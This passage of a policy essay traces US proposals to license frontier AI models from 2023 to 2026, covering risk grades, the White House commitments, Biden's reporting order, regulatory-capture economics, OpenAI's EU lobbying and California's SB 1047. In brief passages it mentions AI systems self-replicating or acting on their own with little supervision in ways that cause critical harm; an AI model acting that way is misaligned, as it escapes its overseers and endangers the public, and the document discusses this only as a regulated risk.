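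Outside experts would then examine the model and the company's own risk assessment, and publish their results or pass them to the regulator. The researchers wanted these experts to have enough expertise, time and access to test the model much as a customer would use it, and warned that a shallow audit could give false assurance. It was undecided who would choose and pay the auditors. At the time, OpenAI selected its own outside testers. It told the NTIA that more clarity was needed on selecting assessors with suitable expertise and incentives, and that the choice of standards to audit against was still open.

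Next would come the decision. *Frontier AI Regulation* sorts models into four grades of risk:

- If the tests find no severe risk, the company may release the model without special restrictions.
- If they find none but leave notable uncertainty, the company may release it under close monitoring, perhaps for twelve months.
- If they find severe risks in some uses, the company may release it with safeguards that block those uses.
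- If they find severe risks that nobody can reduce with enough confidence, the company may not release it, must guard it against theft and should consider deleting it.

If the imagined model could help design vaccines but also predict which variants of a pathogen would escape them, it would fall into the third grade. The company might have to verify its customers' identities, limit their ability to retrain the model, and watch for misuse. If the tests were inconclusive, the company could release the model with fewer restrictions. This rule is more permissive than the drug-style review Marcus had proposed at the hearing, which would have required the developer to show that the benefits outweighed the harms.

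The grades don't specify how much confidence is "enough" or who decides. Congress could have let an expert agency list the dangerous abilities and revise the list, though the agency might have kept extending it. It could instead have written the criteria into the statute, but the researchers expected estimates of the scale and probability of harm to be contentious. They took no position on which agency should do the work. OpenAI also did not propose a deadline for a decision, and the length of the wait might matter as much as the test to a company with $300 million invested in a model.

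After release, the company would monitor the model, because users find abilities that testers missed and new techniques can bring out more abilities in an old model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a lighter risk assessment about every three months, and another before each large update. They admitted that "large" needed a definition. Without one, a developer that changes its model every few weeks could argue that no single change was large.

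Finally, the regulator could revoke the licence. This would work reasonably well for a model running on the company's own computers, because the company could switch it off. If the company had published the weights, other people would already hold copies that it could not switch off. The researchers therefore advised developers to keep weights private until release seemed sufficiently safe, and to avoid uses where a sudden shutdown would itself be dangerous. They did not settle whether the licence should belong to the model, in which case revoking it would remove one product, or to the company, in which case revoking it could close the business, as Graham had pointed out to Altman.

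### The White House commitments and the Senate framework

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary safeguards agreed with seven companies, including OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI reprinted the text in *Moving AI governance forward*. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders try to make their models misbehave before major releases. These tests would cover help with weapons, hacking and the ability to self-replicate. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights, share information about risks with each other and with governments, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, and develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images.

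The commitments to test and report applied only to models more powerful than any on the market, so GPT-4 was exempt, as it would have been under Altman's licence. No company promised to withhold a model that did badly in the tests. The Associated Press reported, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that some of the commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering much the same issues took effect.

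Blumenthal and Hawley, who had led the May hearing, published a one-page framework for regulating AI in early September. Its first proposal was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Under the text from Blumenthal's office, a developer would have to manage risks, test before deployment, govern its data and report serious incidents to hold a licence. The body could audit applicants. The senators also suggested giving state attorneys general enforcement powers alongside it, so the states would keep a role.

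The senators went further than Altman in two ways. They named GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence, so their scheme would have covered OpenAI's main product from the start. They also included AI in high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which was closer to IBM's idea of regulating uses. They did not mention lighter rules for small developers or the power to revoke a licence on their page. They also blurred licensing with registration by saying that companies "should be required to register" with the body that licensed them.

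Hawley signed the framework although in May he had doubted that an agency would help. It partly addressed his objections. It proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to limit regulatory capture, and gave people harmed by AI the right to sue, which he had wanted. This suggests that a licensing body had support in both parties, at least from the two senators who had studied the idea most closely.

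Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), based on a copy collected a year later.

### The reporting duty of October 2023

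President Biden acted without waiting for Congress, issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. He directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans, their security and safety tests, and who held the model weights. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had tentatively suggested in July. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

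Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them, including their location. The order set the threshold at a theoretical 10²⁰ operations per second, a speed at which a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Biden also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. This was a much weaker version of OpenAI's suggestion to license computing providers.

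In the researchers' terms, the order provided visibility and began to set standards by directing federal agencies to write guidelines for testing. It did not include the kind of enforcement a licence provides. A developer whose tests showed that its model could help make a pathogen had to send the government the results, but could then release the model anyway. The imagined company would have given notice and run the tests, but only the company itself would have decided whether to release the model.

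President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was issued. No statute required the reporting, so he could end the duty without Congress. An act of Congress would have survived the change of president, though a hostile administration could have enforced it weakly.

### Why no licensing statute followed

Congress passed no licensing law partly because the details of a licence were still undefined. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expected the Senate framework to become the basis of a bill, but thought Congress would first have to define the key elements of a licence. In *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, also called for specific criteria for which systems needed a licence and a body that could adjust those criteria as algorithms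 improved.

Difficulty in defining which models to cover cannot fully explain why Congress passed no licensing law, because the White House wrote a workable threshold in a few lines within six months of the hearing and let the Commerce Department update it. It was harder to set the standard a model must meet to get a licence. The government can require reports without such a standard, but an agency needs one to refuse licences, and in 2023 the tests were too immature to support one.

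The proposals also gave Congress little reason to hurry. Altman wanted licences for future models, and *Frontier AI Regulation* advised waiting for evidence of large-scale danger, so a legislator could agree with both without acting. The NTIA reviewed openly published models, as Biden's order required, and found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting their weights, though it wanted the government to keep the option of restricting future models. The commitments and the executive order had already covered the easier parts of the programme, which probably reduced the pressure for a law, although the companies had presented their commitments as an interim step towards one.

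After January 2025 the White House opposed licensing outright. Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, disclaims any mandatory licensing. It invites developers to give federal agencies access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft would have asked for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). Trump pulled that draft in May, reportedly because he feared that it would hold back American companies competing with China. Altman had raised the same worry with Welch in 2023 as a risk to manage when creating the agency, but by 2026 it had become a reason for having no mandatory review.

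Ten days after signing that order, the administration imposed a licence by another route. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, had just released Fable 5, a public version of its powerful Mythos model. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had asked the company to pause its latest releases but failed to persuade it. The Commerce Department then sent a letter under export-control law requiring a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models. Anthropic complied by cutting off access to both. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) described this as exactly the licensing regime that the June order had disclaimed. The official told Axios that access had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security apparatus, which might happen within a few weeks.

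The episode weakens the argument that licensing could wait until models became dangerous, since the government had judged two models too risky to leave on sale. Had Congress acted, a statute could have set the threshold, the tests and the grounds for refusal in advance, for every developer. Instead, one company received a letter after its model was on the market. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed mandatory testing before release as something Congress might consider.

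## The charge that licensing would protect the leading firms

Altman had asked for a law that would forbid OpenAI's future work without a government licence, and many people in the technology industry suspected that he wanted it to hold back everyone else. Marcus and Hawley had both raised the danger of regulatory capture at the hearing. From June 2023, investors, open-source developers and some of the best-known researchers in AI went further and accused the leading companies of seeking it. They were making one claim about effect, that a licence might favour the firms already in front whatever anyone intended, and another about Altman's motive. Economists have studied the effect for half a century, but their work is less help in judging a motive.

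### Why an industry might want regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This contradicts the common assumption that governments regulate to protect the public. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though readers now identify him with the idea.

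Stigler argued that an industry with political influence has reason to prefer limits on entry to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then claim a share of it. He therefore expected every industry with enough power to seek control over entry. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938, and that the number of federally licensed trucking companies had fallen for decades while the freight they carried grew immensely.

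Stigler's most telling example comes from the 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to lorries. By then every state limited the weight of lorries. Texas and Louisiana set a limit of 7,000 pounds of cargo for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for those that served only one. Comparing the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many lorries and where railways mainly made long hauls, on which lorries were a weaker threat. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, so public concerns had some influence alongside private ones.

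Stigler thought politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, so under his theory the largest firms do not always win. He cited oil import quotas, under which the smallest refiners received 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. Critics still think he claimed too much. A contributor to ProMarket listed five core weaknesses in the article, starting with its sweeping "as a rule". The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version of the theory, in which a rule can improve safety on balance and still hurt competition, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For example, drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

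Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) added an account of how such rules win support. Yandle had joined a federal economic council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators about costs. He found that many already understood economics, and that some companies were afraid he would succeed in removing expensive rules. He compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the laws remove legal competition. Yandle thought the most successful campaigns of this kind needed a real public concern, as alcohol was. By this account, sincere and self-interested campaigners can support the same law, so one supporter's sincerity is not evidence of another's motives.

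Critics of AI licensing had in mind a mechanism described by Salop and Scheffman in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), in which a company profits by making its competitors' costs rise. A company that cuts its prices to ruin a competitor loses money at once, in the hope of recovering it later. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, even if the competitor stays in business. Suppose a new rule costs smaller firms $3 per customer and the leading firm only $1, and the market price rises by $2 as a result. The leader then earns $1 more on each customer it keeps. The strategy is profitable if the price rises by more than the leader's own average cost does. The price rises most when customers have no good alternative, and hardly at all when they can easily do without the product. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards and government regulation as ways to raise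 rivals' costs.

### A licence that costs five million dollars

Testing, audits and lawyers cost a developer roughly the same however many customers it has, so a licence would probably raise fixed costs more than the cost of each sale. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a licence costs every developer $5 million a year. One firm has revenue of $1 billion, the other $10 million, and each keeps a fifth of its revenue as profit.

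| | Revenue of $1 billion | Revenue of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Profit of $200 million | Profit of $2 million |
| Every developer pays $5 million | Cost is 0.5% of revenue; profit of $195 million | Cost is 50% of revenue; loss of $3 million |
| Small developers pay $100,000 under lighter rules | Cost is 0.5% of revenue; profit of $195 million | Cost is 1% of revenue; profit of $1.9 million |

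If every firm pays $5 million, the small firm cannot raise its prices by half without losing its customers, so it closes or sells itself. The large firm is also $5 million poorer, so the rule helps it only if it picks up enough of the lost business. If it wins all of a closed rival's customers and keeps a fifth of what they pay, it gains $2 million a year, and three such rivals must close for it to come out ahead. Fewer might be enough, since it has already paid for its model and new customers cost little to serve. *Raising rivals' fixed costs* (2015) shows that, in many models of industries with few competitors, a well-placed firm can gain from this strategy even if its own fixed costs rise as much as its rivals' or more.

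But Altman had asked for lighter rules for small developers. With the exemption, the small firm stays in business with $1.9 million in profit. No customers move, so the large firm loses $5 million without gaining any business. The argument that licensing would crush small companies largely fails for those that keep working below the threshold.

The charge still applies to companies that try to grow. The exemption depended mainly on the model, so a small company that trained a frontier model would need a licence. Suppose the firm with $10 million in revenue raises $100 million to train one. It would have to pay the $5 million licensing cost. If the agency takes six months to decide and the firm spends $4 million a month on staff and computers in that time, the delay costs another $24 million. Together these add 29% to the cost of the project. The large firm may wait as long for its own next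 model, but it has revenue from its previous model in the meantime.

How much this matters depends on details Altman left open. The $100 million for training is a larger obstacle than the licence, and investors who can supply it can probably pay for the licence too. With a compute threshold, only companies already spending heavily would need a licence. The capability threshold that Altman preferred could also apply to a firm that had found a cheap way to build a powerful model, and for that firm $5 million might be a large part of the budget. However, OpenAI's written answers to the senators covered only models likely to surpass those already cleared, so a newcomer that merely matched a cleared model might escape licensing, and the burden would fall on the leading firm.

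Developers who publish their model weights would face a different problem. They could not withdraw a model if ordered to, so a revocable licence might in practice ban open publication above the threshold, however rich the developer. Altman's exemption for open-source projects would not have helped, because it applied only below the same threshold.

### The critics of 2023

The most prominent accuser was Marc Andreessen, an investor whose venture capital firm, a16z, funds start-ups. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) borrowed Yandle's story, replacing Sunday closing with the Prohibition of the 1920s. The Baptists, he wrote, truly believed that AI might destroy humanity. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" safe from start-ups and open source. He thought the bootleggers generally win, and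 gave Dodd-Frank as his example because the biggest banks grew larger after it. He proposed letting large companies and start-ups build as fast as they could, with no regulatory barriers to open source. Fortune (2023) reported in July that he had repeated the comparison on a podcast that a16z sponsored.

Andreessen also dismissed the danger that the licence was meant to address. He called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that software is not alive and has no goals. He added that existing law already forbids nearly every harmful use. If he was right, a licence would add no safety, and any loss of competition would be unjustified. Otherwise, the trade-off is the one Peltzman describes, between safety and competition, and the benefit to large firms does not settle it. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating Andreessen's essay, objected that Andreessen questioned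 everyone else's motives but never examined his own, although he would grow richer as AI succeeded.

Open-source developers cared more about who would be allowed to study and change the technology than about start-ups' profits. Jeremy Howard, an early critic whose organisation fast.ai gives away courses and software, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that licensing and surveillance of models would probably fail to make people safer and might concentrate power to an unsustainable degree. He favoured openness and broad consultation, so that many people could understand the risks and work out how to counter them.

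In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group who had taught Altman at Stanford, told the *Australian Financial Review* that requiring licences for AI was a "massively, colossally dumb idea" that would crush innovation. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes him as saying that some large companies would rather not compete with open source, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Ng named nobody, but in May Altman had signed a public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. In a letter to readers, *Keep Open Source Free*, Ng supported regulating applications, such as a medical device that uses a model, but not the model itself. Montgomery of IBM had asked the Senate for much the same thing.

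Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", in a post reproduced in a forum thread called *Regulate Us!*. He told Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had warned of extinction, that Hinton was giving them ammunition, and predicted that a small number of companies would control AI. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) also quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, who thought the leading companies were using talk of extinction to promote their products. She and others suspected that such talk also drew attention away from present harms such as copyright theft and lost jobs. This charge is separate from regulatory capture because it does not depend on Congress passing a law.

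Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. This is a good answer to the suggestion that companies invented the fear, but companies could still have been exploiting it, and LeCun had allowed for this by calling Hinton's help inadvertent. Elon Musk, whose own AI company was then a few months old, answered Ng that the risk came from computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". Altman had made a similar point to Welch in the Senate, saying that the pressure should fall on the few leading firms. The largest technology companies also did not behave as if fear of extinction helped them. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, largely brushed the subject aside when WIRED asked him about it in June 2023.

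The critics also had interests, since a16z makes money from start-ups and Meta was giving away models that competed with OpenAI's paid ones. Neither their interests nor Altman's refute the arguments they made. The charge was still being made in 2024, when Jai Ramaswamy, a16z's chief legal officer, wrote that major incumbents had used a series of Senate forums on AI to promote licensing structures that would largely cut out competitors. Ng repeated the accusation in a later letter, *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, but said a new White House order on frontier models, which contained no "stifling" rules, was a reasonable compromise.

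Academic work on AI policy has been more cautious than either side, and Guha and colleagues treated entrenchment only as a possibility. Congress never passed the proposed licensing requirement, so nobody can measure its effect on competition. The evidence comes from other industries, such as airlines, trucking, banking and drugs, where licensing often did hinder newcomers.

### OpenAI's requests to the European Union

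The theory can show who would gain from a licence, but evidence about OpenAI's motive has to come from its conduct. The first such evidence came from Europe. The AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, placed its strictest general duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on systems classed as "high risk". On 20 June 2023, while Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published documents that TIME had obtained from the Commission under freedom of information rules.

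Three OpenAI employees had met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT. The official record notes their concern that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk. A Commission source told TIME that they said they knew of the risks and were doing all they could, but "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper, which made four main requests:

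- **General-purpose systems.** One draft exempted developers that excluded high-risk uses in their instructions, unless they had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI wanted to delete this exception, because it would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It offered instead to make the exemption depend on regular assessments of misuse and reasonable steps against it.
- **Realistic text and images.** A proposal in the European Parliament would have made a system high risk if its output could falsely pass for human writing or for a real person. OpenAI feared that this would cover both GPT-3, its language model at the time, and its image generator DALL·E. It asked legislators to rely on the Act's labelling rules.
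- **Updates.** A substantial change to a high-risk system would require a new official assessment. OpenAI wanted to exempt changes made for safety, provided that the company withdrew any that turned out to cause harm.
- **Schools and hiring.** OpenAI accepted that systems which decide whom to employ should be high risk. It wanted to leave out uses such as drafting job advertisements or exam questions that a person then checks.

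The text that the Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 largely met these requests. It did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it dropped the proposal on realistic content. It gave providers of foundation models a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported a separate category for these models. Legislators had also exempted systems that merely assist human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said of the company, "They got what they asked for."

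OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had commented on the draft in 2022 because policymakers asked it to, and that it had drawn on its experience of releasing GPT-3 safely. The spokesperson said that the Act had changed a great deal since then and that OpenAI still supported the EU's goal of ensuring that people build and use AI tools safely.

The documents do not show that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft, Google and the US government had lobbied in the same direction. In October 2022, the US government warned that risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers would be very burdensome and sometimes impossible, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). ChatGPT's sudden popularity then surprised EU legislators and gave them their own reasons to rewrite the text, according to *General-purpose AI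 regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). The law that the EU adopted in 2024 still puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, according to *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI now publishes summaries of its training data to comply.

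OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels reveals a gap between its public and private positions, though a narrower one than TIME's headline suggests. The white paper concerned GPT-3, which the 2023 proposal would also have left alone, so the company consistently argued that strict rules should not cover its existing products. The two positions differed on who would check the company. In Brussels, OpenAI described its own safeguards and asked legislators to treat such safeguards as grounds for an exemption. Eight months later in Washington, Altman wanted independent auditors and an agency that could refuse to license a model. OpenAI had not suggested either to the Europeans, who were writing a binding law. Leufer summarised the white paper's message as "trust us to self-regulate". In May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, Altman also told reporters in London that OpenAI might cease operating in Europe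 if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the warning.

However, the lobbying does not fit well with the theory of raising rivals' costs. A high-risk label on every general-purpose model would have imposed fixed costs that large firms bear more easily than small ones, yet OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all opposed it. They were trying to lower their own costs, which is ordinary lobbying and can be explained without a theory of capture.

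### Four explanations and what each predicts

By the summer of 2023, at least four explanations of Altman's endorsement were plausible, and they could all be partly true. They lead to different predictions about what OpenAI would do once a legislature drafted a bill that covered its next models.

Altman may have believed what he said. His 2015 posts and Marcus's impression of him at the hearing support this. If he was sincere, one would expect OpenAI to have accepted binding rules that slowed it down and cost it money, and to have answered bills it opposed with alternatives that still let an outside authority stop a release. It would also have kept asking for such an authority after the idea became unpopular. A sincere supporter can still oppose a badly drafted bill, so opposition to one bill would be weak evidence of insincerity.

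If Altman backed licensing to gain a competitive advantage, OpenAI would probably have pressed for a statute quickly, because licensing could not keep competitors out until it became law. It would also have favoured rules that weigh on newcomers and open-weight developers, tried to narrow the exemption for small firms, and lost interest if it fell behind its rivals. The 2023 record gives this explanation mixed support at best. Altman volunteered the exemption, and OpenAI's written answers left the threshold undefined, which would be odd for a company eager to shut others out.

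Altman may instead have supported licensing to win political goodwill while giving up little. Senators liked hearing a chief executive ask for regulation, and the licence would not have applied to any product then on sale. If that was his motive, one would expect him to support the principle warmly, stay vague about details, object to any bill close to passing and fall silent once the people in power no longer wanted to hear about licences. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe fits this explanation well, since the company praised the aims of the AI Act while trying to exempt its own products from the strictest rules.

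Finally, he may have believed in licensing in 2023 and later changed his mind, for example because Chinese developers caught up or tests for dangerous abilities remained unreliable. If so, OpenAI would have supported strong bills at first, then changed its position after some identifiable event and explained why. It would also have applied the new view to every bill, including those that would have benefited the company, and moved back towards licensing if the evidence of danger grew.

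The goodwill and revision explanations are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that support would fade after January 2025, when the White House turned against licensing. The best evidence therefore comes from before that date. A company that changed its mind because of later events should have welcomed a strong bill in 2024, whereas one that only wanted goodwill would already have objected.

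## OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was OpenAI's first chance in the United States to accept binding safety rules for its future models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, wrote the bill. Its sponsors were two advocacy groups and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the warning about extinction that Altman signed in May 2023. OpenAI came out against the bill a week before it passed.

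### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses at the end of August, covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The compute threshold matched the one in President Biden's executive order, which was still in force. At 2023 prices 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, so the two conditions would at first have covered much the same models, but probably not as computing became cheaper. The state's Government Operations Agency was to update the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation, so a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model for $60 million would have been exempt.

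The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other comparably grave harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, which addressed the common objection that a chatbot only repeats what is on the internet.

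Before training began, SB 1047 would have required a company spending $300 million to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe how the company would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company would have had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything that endangered public safety, and the attorney general could have asked for the full version. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so a company that had published its weights would not have had to recall them, which would have been impossible.

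The bill required the company to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, or materially help someone else cause it, before releasing the model or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. The company also had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests. The bill forbade both release and such internal use if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable, but the company made that judgement itself. Its first signed statement of compliance was due within 30 days after release, and it did not have to wait for a response.

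From 2026 the company would also have had to undergo a yearly outside audit of its compliance and publish a redacted report. It would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of the weights or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. Firms that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. In 2023 OpenAI had suggested going further and licensing such firms.

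SB 1047 would also have protected whistleblowers by forbidding developers to stop employees from telling the attorney general or the labour commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks would have had the same protection.

The attorney general would enforce these requirements in court. If a violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a later violation. For the imagined company, that would be $30 million and then $90 million. A court could also award damages and order the company to stop the violation.

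### What the August amendments removed

Wiener had already softened the bill on 15 August. The March version would have created a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The amendments removed this entity, the Frontier Model Division, and had developers submit their safety measures to the attorney general instead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). They also removed a penalty for perjury. The bill still provided for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts on weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity and one member each from the AI industry and the open-source community. The board would approve the state's regulations and guidance but have no power over individual models.

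The legal standard also changed from "reasonable assurance" that a developer's models would not cause a catastrophe to "reasonable care", the campaign group Consumer Watchdog reported. Reasonable assurance would have required a developer to have grounds for confidence that its model was safe, whereas a developer can take reasonable care and still turn out to be wrong.

Press accounts of the amendments described enforcement as weaker than it was. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices until a catastrophe had happened, though the state could still ask a company to cease a dangerous operation. The bill's final text let the attorney general seek penalties for an imminent threat as well as for actual harm, and it listed court orders among the remedies without requiring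 any harm. The state had lost the ability to fine a company for careless preparation alone.

The amendments did not satisfy everyone who had opposed the bill. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford HAI, said they were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers. The open-source complaint was about who was responsible for altered models. Under the amended bill, a person who spent less than $10 million adapting a covered model did not count as its developer, so the original developer remained responsible. This relieved small firms that build on other people's models but worried Meta, which gave its models away and could not supervise how people used them. On the day of the amendments, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto the bill if it passed.

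### The bill against the 2023 proposal

By the time OpenAI wrote its letter, the bill compared with Altman's five elements as follows.

| 2023 proposal | SB 1047 after the amendments |
|---|---|
| A new federal agency licenses models above a threshold, preferably one of capability | No licence and no approval by any agency; the threshold combines compute and cost |
| The agency can revoke a licence | No licence to revoke; the attorney general can ask a court to stop a developer |
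| A model must pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment | The developer must test the model and may not release it if the risk is unreasonable, but it judges the results itself |
| Independent experts audit models against safety standards | An outside auditor checks every year whether the developer has complied with the bill |
| Smaller developers face lighter rules | Developers have no duties for models that cost $100 million or less to train |

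Wiener was asking for less than Altman had on the most intrusive element, advance approval of models. Altman's proposal would have let an official refuse to let OpenAI release a model, while SB 1047 gave nobody outside the company the power to refuse in advance. Wiener's exemption for small developers was also more generous, since Altman had wanted them to follow at least some rules.

In other respects the bill was more demanding than Altman's five elements, which did not include whistleblower protection, a shutdown capability or penalties that grew with the cost of training. A careful company might also prefer a licence to a duty of reasonable care. A licensing agency tells a developer beforehand whether it may go ahead, whereas SB 1047 would have left the developer to decide for itself and perhaps learn years later that a court disagreed. A supporter of licensing could reasonably have opposed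 the bill for that reason, but OpenAI did not give it. The bill's standard was also close to one OpenAI had recommended in June 2023, when it told senators that courts should consider whether a developer had built reasonable safeguards. SB 1047 would have required courts to consider how good a developer's protocol was, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

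### OpenAI's letter of 21 August

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent the company's objections to Wiener on 21 August, with copies to Newsom and the members of the Assembly. OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely and "the intent behind some of" the bill's provisions, but objected to a state making the rules. Kwon argued that the federal government had to shape and implement the regulation of frontier models because they mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation.

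Kwon developed the security argument furthest. SB 1047 dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, yet it gave enforcement to California's attorney general and a role to a new state board. He thought these risks belonged with federal bodies such as the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies, which had the expertise and could handle the international consequences. He added that states competing with the federal government for scarce experts would spread that expertise more thinly.

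This argument has some merit. A state attorney general does not normally see intelligence about foreign weapons programmes, and few people anywhere could evaluate a frontier model in 2024. But SB 1047 did not rely much on the state's own experts, because the developer did the testing and a private auditor checked its compliance. The bill also drew on federal expertise. Developers had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department testing body that later became CAISI, and California's audit rules had to be consistent with that guidance.

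Kwon warned that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted them, since the bill applied to any company doing business in the state. Withholding models from Californians would have avoided the bill's requirements, but companies would have lost that market, the most populous state. A developer might still have preferred to invest somewhere with a friendlier legislature, but Kwon gave no estimate of how many people or companies would leave.

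He objected to two features of the bill, enforcement by the attorney general and the creation of the board. Both objections concerned California's role. He did not criticise the threshold, the safety protocol, the shutdown capability, the tests, the audits or the whistleblower protections, and he suggested no amendments. He also did not mention licensing, which Altman had asked Congress for fifteen months earlier.

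Kwon saw a role for the states in legislating on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and in helping to build data centres and power plants. He compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which he described as primarily federal responsibilities. The comparison with the internet is weaker than he suggested, since California had passed its own laws on data privacy and net neutrality.

Other opponents argued similarly. A day later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to the governor that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). Unlike OpenAI, the Chamber had not called for licensing in 2023, so its opposition raised no question of consistency.

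### Wiener's reply and the former employees' letter

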